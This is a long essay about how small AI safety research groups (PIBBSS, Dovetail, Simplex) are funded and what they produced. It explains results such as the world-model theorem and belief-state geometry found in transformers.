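Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside a language model into many "features". Researchers then try to interpret these features as concepts. Clarke found that the features are not independent of each other, though it is convenient to treat them that way. Most pairs rarely appear together, but a few do very often, so someone who interprets features one at a time may miss what a group of them represents.

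Agustín Martínez Suñé, who had a doctorate in computer science, combined language models with automated planning, aiming to give measurable guarantees about what an AI agent would do. A planning program works from explicit rules about what each action does, so its plans can be checked in a way that a language model's free-form answers cannot. PIBBSS says the fellowship led to an offer of a postdoctoral post. He is now at Oxford. He also began setting up a scholarship programme for AI safety in Argentina.

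Aron Vallinder studied whether groups of language models can develop indirect reciprocity, the habit of helping those who have a reputation for helping others. A conference on multi-agent systems accepted the work as an extended abstract. Other projects were more theoretical. Magdalena Wache wrote a long formal treatment of Factored Space Models, which describe causes at different levels of detail, and Mateusz Bagiński examined the concepts behind goal-directed thought. Shaun Raviv, a journalist, prepared to write about the field and did no technical research.

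Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. Eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again, and most thought mentoring was more useful than their normal work. One mentor called a piece of interpretability work "a 70th percentile paper".

All of these are PIBBSS's own assessments. It ran the survey, chose which results to publish and offered the full report only to funders. The mentors had helped design the projects they rated. The assessments also lack a comparison with applicants PIBBSS narrowly rejected, some of whom may have moved into AI safety anyway. Weil's paper and Clarke's findings are public, so anyone can judge them, and they show that the fellowship produces real research. It is much harder to say how much of that research would have happened without the fellowship.

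The organisers also found that fellows wanted closer contact with one another, more technical help with experiments and more support after the programme ended. For 2025, the organisers planned a better balance between technical and theoretical projects.

The organizers have published less about later cohorts. For 2025 they added a track on cooperation between AI systems, with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation (*A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*). By early 2026, the total on PrincInt's home page (*Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*) had reached 73 alumni. The first three cohorts account for 50, which leaves about 23 for 2025 if the count covers only fellows. Another cohort came to London in summer 2026.

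Some former fellows now work at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and universities. Adam Shai, whom PIBBSS supported as an affiliate, later co-founded Simplex. An organisation that backs unusual ideas needs only a few successes of that size, but it can't easily promise them to donors in advance.

### Paying for it

PIBBSS has been close to running out of money for much of its existence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the summer fellowship, and about $186,000 came through SFF. The 2024 fellowship had at least four funders, including SFF and the LTFF, but the organisers still had to cancel the closing retreat for lack of money. Feedback afterwards convinced them that a clean ending to the programme mattered more than they had expected.

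In an appeal to donors, PIBBSS estimated from the previous year that one more fellow would cost about $20,000 for three months. It had enough money to continue for about six months and said it could use $3 million or more over the next 18 months. The Manifund proposal gave estimates of $30,000 per fellow, which it noted might be too high, and $50,000 for a six-month affiliate.

These are the costs of adding one person to a programme that already exists. The full budgets in the proposal also include staff and running costs:

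| Budget | Period | Average per month | Technical staff | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 12 months | $100,000 | 4 | 10 |
| $3 million | 18 months | About $167,000 | 7 | 20 |
| $5.1 million | 24 months | About $213,000 | 8 | 20 in each of two years |

Kidd, a Manifund regrantor, contributed $25,000, the minimum the proposal needed to go ahead. That would pay for about a week of even the smallest plan. He didn't give more, partly because he thought PIBBSS was large enough to find money elsewhere.

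Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants totalling $1,686,290, about seven times the 2023 grant, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and dated April 2025. Twenty fellows at $30,000 each would cost only $600,000, so the money must have been meant to cover much of the fixed costs or more than one summer. Good Ventures does not say what period the grants cover.

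Applications for the 2025 fellowship had closed in January, and the programme usually starts in June. If PIBBSS had no firm promise of funding before the official date, it was choosing fellows without knowing whether it could pay for all of them. The organisers had said the previous autumn that they would open applications only after confirming funding, so they may have had an earlier promise or enough money from other funders.

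PIBBSS has since added the winter fellowship and brought back the closing retreat. But Gavin Leech of Arb Research, who has volunteered on its admissions team, wrote on the Manifund page that it usually has less than a year of funding left despite pursuing a long-term strategy. Leech also wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety quite often turn out to have come through PIBBSS.

Open Philanthropy made its grant through a programme for bringing people into work on catastrophic risks, and the grant's stated purpose was to fund a summer fellowship for academics. A theorist who did well in the fellowship and wanted another year on the same problem would need the affiliate programme, which by March 2026 was not taking new people.

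## What did Dovetail's first $60,000 buy?

Dovetail is a small agent foundations group led by Alex Altair, whose defence of theory without experiments came up earlier. Altair dropped out of college twice and was later a fellow at MIRI, a trainee at MATS and a project lead at AI Safety Camp. The group has no office, and its members work remotely.

Dovetail's *Our research agenda* starts by observing that everyone who thinks powerful AI could destroy humanity relies on conceptual arguments. Many engineers find these arguments unconvincing, and developers can get little precise guidance from them beyond the advice to stop. Dovetail wants to turn parts of the arguments into theorems so that a sceptic could see exactly which assumptions to dispute. It also hopes to find mathematical properties that separate safe systems from dangerous ones, such as how strongly a system optimises and whether it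 does so only within a limited domain.

Much of this work concerns what Altair calls the agent structure problem. The conjecture is that any system that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's internal structure, such as a model of the world it acts in. The group admits that problems like this have no well-defined success criteria yet, because part of the work is finding definitions that other researchers will accept.

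### Four fellows at $25 an hour

The LTFF gave Altair $60,000. He advertised a fellowship in September 2024 and described how it went in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025). He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow came directly from his AI Safety Camp project.

Altair turned down some applicants whose mathematics was too weak and others who were too advanced for him to help. He noticed that some applicants already cared about agent foundations, while others seemed to be applying for anything related to AI. According to Dovetail's *Contributors*, the fellows were Alfred Harwood, who had a doctorate in physics, the undergraduates José Pedro Faustino and Dalcy Ku, and Daniel C., a master's student. They were much less experienced than a typical group of PIBBSS fellows.

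By mid-February 2025 Altair had spent less than half the grant:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for four fellows, about 1,000 hours in all | about $24,000 |
| Website | $2,600 |
| Logo and illustrations | $800 |
| Copy-editing | $240 |
| Running talks and editing the videos | $200 |
| Total | about $27,800 |

A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one full-time person. At the rate Abram Demski asked for after leaving MIRI, that many hours would have cost the whole $60,000 grant.

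The table leaves out Altair's own time, so the fellowship looks cheaper than it was. The LTFF had allowed him to keep the entire sum as his salary, and he received it in his personal bank account and declared it as income, but he chose to pay other people with it. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he planned for, so he could extend the fellowship by three or four months. He expected this to bring the total to about $60,000, which would leave almost nothing for him.

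### Eight posts and no papers

The fellows wrote eight posts for LessWrong, the forum where much of this field publishes. Four explained existing research. Two contained original results, which Altair called small, and two set out ideas that nobody had yet formalized. Altair also built the website, with a wiki explaining his research agenda. He thought the wiki needed to be about twice as long.

The explainers were partly a training method. Newcomers have to read the literature anyway, and writing it up shows them what they have not understood. Altair also thinks most research is badly explained and that academic journals make this worse. He accepted that good explainers take a long time to write and may have left the fellows less time for new results.

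Altair said the lack of papers was due to a lack of results to put in them. Other three-month programmes do produce papers, but he thought most of their projects were experimental. In three months, a fellow can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse what happens, and often has a paper even if the hypothesis was wrong. An established professor can also give a newcomer a small piece of a larger project. Altair had neither advantage, and found that just bringing people up to speed took about three months, as it had in his AI Safety Camp project.

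That estimate comes from two groups that Altair led, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of the subject from the way he taught it. He let each fellow choose a project, and all four chose different ones. They collaborated less as a result, and he could not keep up with the technical details of every project. In hindsight he thought some of them would have been just as happy working together. He also attributed the lack of papers partly to "a skill issue" of his own, since others had produced comparable work in three months.

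Altair was just as frank about his own research. He listed, as evidence against his ability, that he had worked for three years and had "not produced a result". He counted getting a grant as evidence in his favour, but he had seen people he considered a poor use of the money win funding repeatedly. Few grant recipients write this about themselves in public. It gives a funder a more honest picture than a list of posts would, though it doesn't show whether the next three years would go better.

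### From the first grant to ARIA

Harwood became Altair's co-leader. By September 2025 the group had a grant from ARIA, and ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the project under Harwood's name. ARIA's grants of this type can be up to £500,000. The LTFF's money may have mattered most because it kept Harwood in the field long enough to help run the group, although he had already taken part in AI Safety Camp and might have stayed without the money.

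Dovetail (2025) then advertised for a second group of fellows, and Dovetail (2026) for another the following spring:

| | First round, 2024–25 | Second round, 2025–26 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | LTFF | ARIA | ARIA |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, full-time | £62,400 a year, full-time (£30 an hour) |
| Initial period | About three months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Possible extension | Three or four months | Up to one year in all | Only if there is money |
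| Location | Anywhere | Preferably Britain | Britain only |

Fellows who joined Dovetail in autumn 2025, under the earlier of its two ARIA-funded offers, could hope to stay for a year. Dovetail described the first ten weeks as an extended trial for working together longer. The 2026 offer paid about 73% more, but the funding conditions required the fellowship to end by mid-August. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised it in its bulletin on 22 April, and the latest start date was 1 June. A fellow who started then and worked full-time would earn £12,000 over the summer, with no promise of anything afterwards.

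According to both advertisements, people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. Altair's estimate in the retrospective is three months, perhaps because being ready to solve a problem takes longer than seeing how the concepts relate to it. If six weeks is right, a ten-week fellow would have about a month left for research, but three months is longer than the whole fellowship. Dovetail asks for a write-up at the end but warns applicants that big results usually take longer than ten weeks.

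### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Santiago Cifuentes joined in November 2025 and had a full paper by early February 2026, in about the time Altair had said it takes to get started. Cifuentes had the advantage of starting from a theorem that others had already proved and that Dovetail's 2025 advertisement had suggested adapting as a project.

The theorem comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reliably carry out a wide range of long tasks must have an internal model of how the world works. Some researchers had hoped to build capable agents that have no such model and simply react to what they observe.

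The world in the theorem has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is a list of these probabilities, accurate to within some error.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a workshop and then repairing a machine, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible performance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

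Suppose the agent meets that standard for every goal up to depth n. Anyone who can set it goals and see its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, suppose an action works half the time and an agent succeeds only half as often as it could. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, its choices reveal the action's chance of working to within 10 percentage points. At 10,001 steps, the error is at most one point. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

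The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. The researcher asks for 20 pushes and gives the agent two ways to succeed. It can first press a red button, in which case the door must open at most k times, or a blue button, in which case the door must open more than k times. The agent can always return to the door and has unlimited time, so only the door's probability determines which bet is better. The agent's first action shows which bet it prefers.

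The researcher repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the door opens 35% of the time, a perfect agent will press blue up to k = 6 and red from k = 7 onwards. With 20 pushes, the switch at k = 7 gives an estimate of 7/20, or 35%. More pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may pick the worse bet, but only if that bet's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one, which limits how far the switch can move.

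This is stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite to argue that anything controlling a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that an ideal controller acts deterministically, and such a controller could take the same action in every state. Altair had once hoped to have that theorem checked by computer, but the cost put him off.

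Richens and colleagues also proved that the conclusion fails for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. For agents that do meet the conditions, the theorem shows only that their behaviour contains the information, not that they use a model to plan.

No real agent is likely to meet the standard for every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the method on agents trained in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result is encouraging, though the world was tiny.

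### What Cifuentes added

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that much simpler goals are enough for the proof.

Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could qualify by choosing at random, without learning anything. In the door example, an agent that always tosses a coin between red and blue wins half the time, whatever the door's probability. Its success is always at least half the best possible, but a researcher can learn nothing about that probability from its choices. With a failure rate below one half, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough, and the researcher looks for the point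 where its preference changes.

The error is now at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L / (3n) + 1 / n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

Here n is the number of attempts, and the goals have depth 2n + 1. The error still shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. In an example with 20 attempts, a true probability of 35% and a failure rate of 0.2, the estimate could be 25%, 30% or 35%. Random agents must still learn about their world, but what they have learned can be inferred less precisely from their choices.

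The extension to partly observed worlds is easier to prove and less informative than one might expect. An agent that moves at random through a finite, connected world will eventually return to the door as often as it needs to, even if it never knows where it is. Delay carries no penalty, so the agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it places its bet. After that, random movement works as well as any other strategy.

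The theorem therefore holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and explains that it depends on defining goals in terms of the true states of the world, which lets an agent achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to the agent's observations, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly without learning any of the probabilities. Penalizing slowness might also make the theorem false. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the world one could recover from an agent with observation-based goals, which is probably the more useful question for real systems.

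The third change most directly addresses the request in Dovetail's advertisement for a more plausible set of goals. To bet that a door will open at most seven times in 20 pushes, the original agent has to accept a goal that lists every order in which this could happen. The number of orders grows exponentially with the number of pushes. Cifuentes replaced these goals with a choice between two sequences, one in which the door opens r times in a row and one in which it stays shut s times in a row.

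If a door opens with probability p, the chance of r openings in a row is pʳ and the chance of s failures in a row is (1 − p)ˢ. When p is 35%, a perfect agent prefers two openings in a row (12.3%) to five failures in a row (11.6%), but prefers four failures in a row (17.9%) to two openings. Those two answers place p between about 34.6% and 38.2%. More questions narrow the range, and the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem. Cifuentes proved this for agents that do not choose at random.

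The paper is a solid result for three months' work, and anyone who knows the mathematics can check it. Its success fits Altair's explanation of the first fellowship. Cifuentes had exact definitions, a proof to adapt and a list of assumptions to remove, while most problems on Dovetail's agenda still lack exact definitions.

### What other fellows published in 2026

Winter Cross, another fellow, worked directly on the agent structure problem. The world-model theorem treats the agent as a black box, so it cannot show how the agent is built. In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Cross, 2026), the agent is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. Cross asks how such a machine performs as its environment keeps growing and new goals appear.

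A lookup table can do well in a small environment by listing the right action for each situation. But a finite table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on one default action, so in the long run its performance can grow no faster than that of a machine that always takes that action. Any machine whose performance grows faster than that of every one-action machine therefore can't be a lookup table. It must take each of at least two actions in response to infinitely many inputs, and a machine with finitely many states can do this only if it contains at least two separate loops.

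Loops are a very weak form of structure, found in many machines that nobody would call agents. Cross says the result is a long way from identifying an agent. But it lets us infer something about the inside of a system purely from how well the system performs, which is the kind of theorem Altair wanted. Cross suggests that later work could look for world models or search processes by assuming more about the environment.

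Some of the other work was closer to the first group's explainers. Dovetail scheduled closing talks for early 2026, including Léo Cymbalista's introduction to computational mechanics, Margot Stakenborg's talk on world models and Guillermo Martin's on the reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis is the idea that an agent's goals can all be expressed as maximising a numerical reward.

Cross has since continued with Dovetail and worked on its other aim, formalising the arguments about risk. In one post, Cross examines when unlimited optimisation of an imperfect goal leads to catastrophe. Replying to a reader, Cross explained that the result doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because that would require knowing which imperfect goals training is likely to produce.

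*The Probability of an Event under a Simplicity Prior* (Cross, 2026) shows that assuming training favours simple goals is not enough to determine the probability of catastrophe. A simplicity prior gives more probability to functions that short programs can produce, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Cross constructs languages that bring the probability of catastrophe as close to 1 as one likes by reserving the shortest programs for a catastrophic function, or as close to 0 by reserving them for a harmless one. Anyone arguing from simplicity, for danger or for safety, first has to show which language matches how real systems learn.

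## How did Simplex turn one result into a research institute?

The founders of Simplex, the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the theoretical physicist Paul Riechers, look for a world model inside a neural network, whereas the theorem that Santiago Cifuentes extended at Dovetail is about inferring one from an agent's choices. They use computational mechanics to calculate what the network's internal activity should look like, then check whether it does. They first did this in 2024, with a very small network. Within a year they had the backing of the Astera Institute, a private research organisation in California with an endowment of more than $3 billion.

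### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

Suppose someone behind a screen repeatedly tosses one of two coins and calls out the results. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Before each toss, the person has a 10% chance of switching coins. This is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols an observer can see. To predict the next toss as well as possible, a listener needs the probability that each coin is in use. Researchers in computational mechanics call these probabilities a belief state.

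The table shows the chance of each combination of swap and result, given the coin that was in use before:

| Coin before, coin tossed | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| A, then B | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| B, then A | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| B, then B | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

After each symbol x, the listener uses Bayes' rule to replace the old belief b with a new one, b′:

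b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)**1**)

Here b is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. The four numbers in the heads column above make up T(heads). **1** is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up the entries of bT(x). The denominator is therefore the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

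A listener who starts with no idea which coin is in use has the belief (0.5, 0.5). Then the person calls heads. The entry for coin A is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.40, and the entry for coin B is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10. Dividing each entry by their sum, 0.5, gives the new belief (0.8, 0.2). If the next call is tails, the same calculation gives about (0.42, 0.58). The tails counts for more than the earlier heads because the person may have swapped the coins in between, so the later toss is better evidence about the coin now in use.

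An ideal predictor needs only two internal states for the earlier stream of digits, in which a 0 follows every 1. The listener here needs many more, because almost every new sequence of tosses leads to a slightly different belief. Riechers explained the difference to Filan in a 2024 podcast interview, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. If the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, a predictor can eventually manage with a finite set of beliefs. Otherwise, the number of possible beliefs is usually infinite.

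### A fractal inside a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then emits the letter that belongs to the resulting state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

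A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for no information. The first letter moves the point from the centre to one of three positions, each near a corner. There are nine possible positions after two letters and 59,049 after ten. An A moves every point towards the A corner, but points that started in different places stay apart, so the pattern shrinks into a distorted copy of itself near that corner. B and C do the same at the other corners. The full pattern is therefore a fractal, made of three smaller copies of itself, each made of three still smaller ones, and so on.

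The researchers trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next letter from at most ten previous letters. They never showed it the hidden states or the correct beliefs. At each position in a text, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. In this network the list had 64 numbers.

For every possible input, the researchers recorded this list, a, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct belief, b. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that brought Wa + c closest to b. In effect, they were looking for a flat, two-dimensional slice through a 64-dimensional space with each point in its predicted position. They found one, and it showed the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical point in the triangle was off by about 0.02, on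 a scale where 1 means certainty.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce an attractive shape by accident. To test this, the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, and the regression then put every point near the centre. They also fitted the regression on a random 20% of the data, and it worked about equally well on the other 80%. The pattern was missing at the start of training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

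In Mess3, two beliefs that are far apart also give different predictions for the next letter, so a network that tracked only the next letter might produce much the same picture. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal predictor of this process passes through 36 distinct beliefs, several of which give the same odds for the next bit. The distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, while the next-bit predictions explained only 31%, so the network had kept information that it would need only later.

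This time no single layer contained the pattern, and the researchers found it only by combining all the layers. Shai told Filan that they had not been looking for this, but that the theory explains it in hindsight. The last layer needs only enough information to predict the next bit, so by then the network can drop distinctions that don't affect that prediction.

The theory also doesn't explain why a linear map should be enough to recover the beliefs. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without storing beliefs in this form. Trained networks do store beliefs linearly, which makes them easier to read, but this is a discovery about training rather than a consequence of the theory.

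### From toy processes towards language models

The founders listed three risks in their 2024 funding request on Manifund. First, computational mechanics mostly describes optimal predictors, but real AI systems are not optimal. Second, the theory applies to any predictor whatever its design, so it may miss behaviour that depends on the architecture. Third, nobody knew whether the method would work on the largest models. The processes in the founding paper had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. A complete belief about the process behind all human text would need far more numbers than any residual stream can hold.

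The architecture was the first of these problems to yield. Bayes' rule works through a text one symbol at a time, because each new belief depends on the last. In a transformer, the attention mechanism moves information between positions, and it handles them all in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what is the best that attention can do under this restriction. Their answer is a sum:

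r = π + Σ [ P(state now | the symbol at position s) − π ]

π is the long-run probability of each hidden state, which is one third for Mess3, and the sum runs over every position s up to the present. Each symbol adds a correction, calculated as if it were the only symbol the predictor had seen. In Mess3 the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back, where x is the chance of moving to any one of the other states. When x is 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a symbol three steps back has about 17% of the influence of the latest one. The attention weights in the trained networks fell off at this rate. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal close to the one the equation gives, which differs from the correct pattern of beliefs. A later part of the network then transformed it into the correct pattern.

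If x is above one third, the factor is negative and the process usually leaves its current state, so a recent A makes state A less likely now. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a network with one attention head should do badly on such a process. A network with two should manage, by using one head for positive corrections and the other for negative ones. The experiments showed both results. Few theories of neural networks predict how many parts of a given kind a network needs.

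The account fits closely when a state emits its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, but the fit gets gradually worse outside that range, and the founding experiment used 85%. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no equation for the final bending step, and they studied only small transformers trained on Mess3.

Simplex also worked on other kinds of data in the same period. *Simplex Progress Report* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes training networks on sequences of coin tosses, each from one of 29 coins that ranged from almost never landing heads to almost always doing so. When the coin is fair, a good predictor gets worse at first, because a few early heads make a biased coin look likely. The more coins there were in training, the longer the networks took to recover. A network's behaviour on one text can therefore depend on everything else it trained on. In another project,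 networks learned processes that would take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to describe, but only a handful of numbers with the mathematics of quantum theory. The networks learned the shorter description, although nothing about them is physically quantum.

Scale is the hardest of the three problems, and Simplex's main contribution to it so far is *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). Someone who wants to predict both the weather and the football results can hold two separate beliefs instead of a probability for every combination. The researchers ran five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into a single stream of 432 different symbols. The network received no indication that each symbol combined five parts. Five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, compared with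 3⁵ − 1 = 242 for a belief about all the combinations.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. A belief about all the combinations would have needed 135 dimensions to reach 95%. A bigger network, with ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave a similar result.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. This creates links between the five parts that separate beliefs cannot capture, so a network that keeps those beliefs separate predicts less well than it could. The networks' internal representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed at that size when there was little noise, but slowly expanded to improve the predictions when there was a lot. This is a start on the problem of non-optimal prediction, because it describes one way a network falls short of the ideal.

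It also suggests how a large model might work within a limited number of dimensions. Representing ten three-state parts jointly takes 59,048 dimensions, but representing them separately takes only 20 in total. Human language may not divide up so neatly, and Shai and colleagues say only that it is plausible that larger models behave the same way.

A regression can show that beliefs are present in a network, but not that the network uses them. In *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues tested whether networks do use them. The team work mostly at XOR Labs in London and nearby universities, and two of them had also worked on Simplex's factored paper. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that react to each other, and found a separate belief about each agent, with a fit (R²) of at least 0.992. They then overwrote the belief about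 one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence, and the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The method did not work on every process they tried, but where it worked, it showed that the network was relying on the beliefs.

All of these experiments depend on knowing the hidden process, and nobody knows it for real text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson, an independent researcher, searched for belief patterns without knowing the process in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. He extracted features with sparse autoencoders, grouped them, and found 13 groups that seemed to form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Unrelated features can also form these shapes by chance, so he checked whether a point's position in the shape carried more predictive information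 than any single feature. Three groups passed this test clearly for points near the corners, and four for points in the interior. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

As of 2026, the theory makes exact predictions about small networks, but the evidence from larger ones is roughly limited to hints of the same structure in one mid-sized language model. Simplex has a team whose whole job is to find cases where the theory fails, according to Astera's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist*.

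If the method scales, it would help with safety by showing what a model represents as true about its situation, even when its answers suggest something else. A nearer aim is to test existing tools, such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers who use them seldom know which features they should find, but with a process like Mess3 they can calculate the right answer first. One reader of the progress report asked whether such basic research might do more to make AI systems capable than to make them safe. The question is fair, because a good theory of how networks represent the world would be just as useful to the people building them.

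### From two people to a team at Astera

The collaboration began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, now on the PIBBSS board, wrote unexpectedly to Riechers to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers had done his doctorate with James Crutchfield, a leading figure in the field. He thought the idea sounded crazy, because the theory concerns systems that change over time and he understood transformers to pass information in one direction only. Shai, who had met Gietelink Oldenziel at an event, had the same objection. At the time, Shai was training rats for visual neuroscience experiments, and ChatGPT had recently overturned most of what he believed about intelligence.

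Both changed their minds once they saw that a transformer's internal state does change as it reads a text. They began to work on this with the physicist Sarah Marzen, alongside their academic jobs. Riechers was about to take a post in Spain that would have led to tenure, but gave it up.

Small grants and training programmes paid for the founding result. According to *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the forum post that first announced the result, the project started on a Lightspeed Grant, from a scheme meant to give quick decisions, and continued while Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate. Riechers was a MATS trainee for part of the project. He had been warned that the programme might be too junior for him, but he needed to learn about machine learning and found it a great help.

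In June 2024 Simplex, PIBBSS and the research organisation Apart ran a hackathon where eight small teams worked on problems from Simplex's agenda. This let Simplex, a two-person organisation, have outsiders check its work at little expense. One team found the same belief patterns in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one symbol at a time. Another found that networks with too little capacity store a blurred version of the pattern, as the theory implies. The hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task also came from this event.

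That summer the founders asked for money on Manifund to hire two scientists and two engineers for one year. They wrote that they were held back mainly by a lack of people. They had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in speculation grants through SFF. SFF was not due to decide on their full application until the end of September. At the lowest salary Simplex now advertises for a scientist, $30,000 would cover about eleven weeks of one person's pay.

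By February 2025 both founders were listing their affiliation as "Simplex, Astera Institute". That August, Mahalingam (2025) called Simplex an Astera grantee in *Understanding intelligence*, an interview on Astera's website. The 2026 advertisement describes a closer relationship, in which new staff are employees of Astera and the Simplex team leads the safety part of Astera's Neuro-AI programme. The programme also studies the brain and tries to build AI inspired by it. Simplex still has its own name, website and research agenda.

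Seven of the researchers on the February 2026 paper listed Simplex as their affiliation, so the team had at least seven members. It was hiring in the San Francisco Bay Area and in London, where it already had a second group. Astera offered scientists $140,000–200,000 a year and advertised a Senior Research Scientist position at $180,000–400,000. Seven salaries on the lower scale would total about $1 million to $1.4 million a year, less than 0.05% of Astera's endowment.

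In its public descriptions of Simplex, Astera does not say how much support it provides or how long that support will last. The posts advertised for scientists have no stated end date, unlike a ten-week fellowship. On its *AI Safety* page, Astera calls Simplex its largest effort in the field and says the work is moving on to frontier systems. The team no longer has to raise next year's salaries in small amounts, but it now depends heavily on one organisation's continued interest, as MIRI's agent foundations team did until 2024.

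### Why Simplex found a larger backer

The result was unusually easy to appreciate, because a funder who could not follow the mathematics could still see that two pictures matched, one calculated beforehand and one taken from the network. Theorists who work on trust between agents have nothing comparable to show. By the time of the Manifund request, the forum post had become the most upvoted of 2024 on the Alignment Forum, where much of this research appears. Simplex has since put a demonstration on its home page, in which a network with only 42 parameters learns the fractal in the visitor's browser.

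The founders' good credentials also made it easier to believe that they could run a research group. Riechers had published more than 15 papers and spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, and Shai had a doctorate from Caltech and had worked at Stanford. But these credentials had not been enough to raise much money. When Riechers first told people in the field that he had something important to contribute, they were helpful but pointed him to a training programme. The larger offer came after the result. Abram Demski also had good credentials, and he still had to search for a long time to fund a single salary.

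Simplex also suited Astera, which wants to understand brains as well as machines, because Shai had spent more than a decade studying brains. Both founders told Mahalingam that they hoped for a theory of intelligence in general, and Riechers added that they "aren't doing theory for theory's sake". A funder interested only in AI safety might have liked the result as much but offered less. Astera has not published its reasons, but the order of events suggests that the result attracted its attention and the founders' backgrounds helped turn that interest into a long-term commitment.

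Other groups could not easily copy this because it built on computational mechanics, which Crutchfield and colleagues had been developing for decades, mostly at universities. Riechers cites a theorem from 2001 to explain why a good next-word predictor must keep information about the whole future, and Marzen and Crutchfield had studied Mess3 in 2017. Shai and Riechers needed only months of funding to get their first result because they could apply a finished theory to a new object.

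## What do the ILIAD conferences and courses provide?

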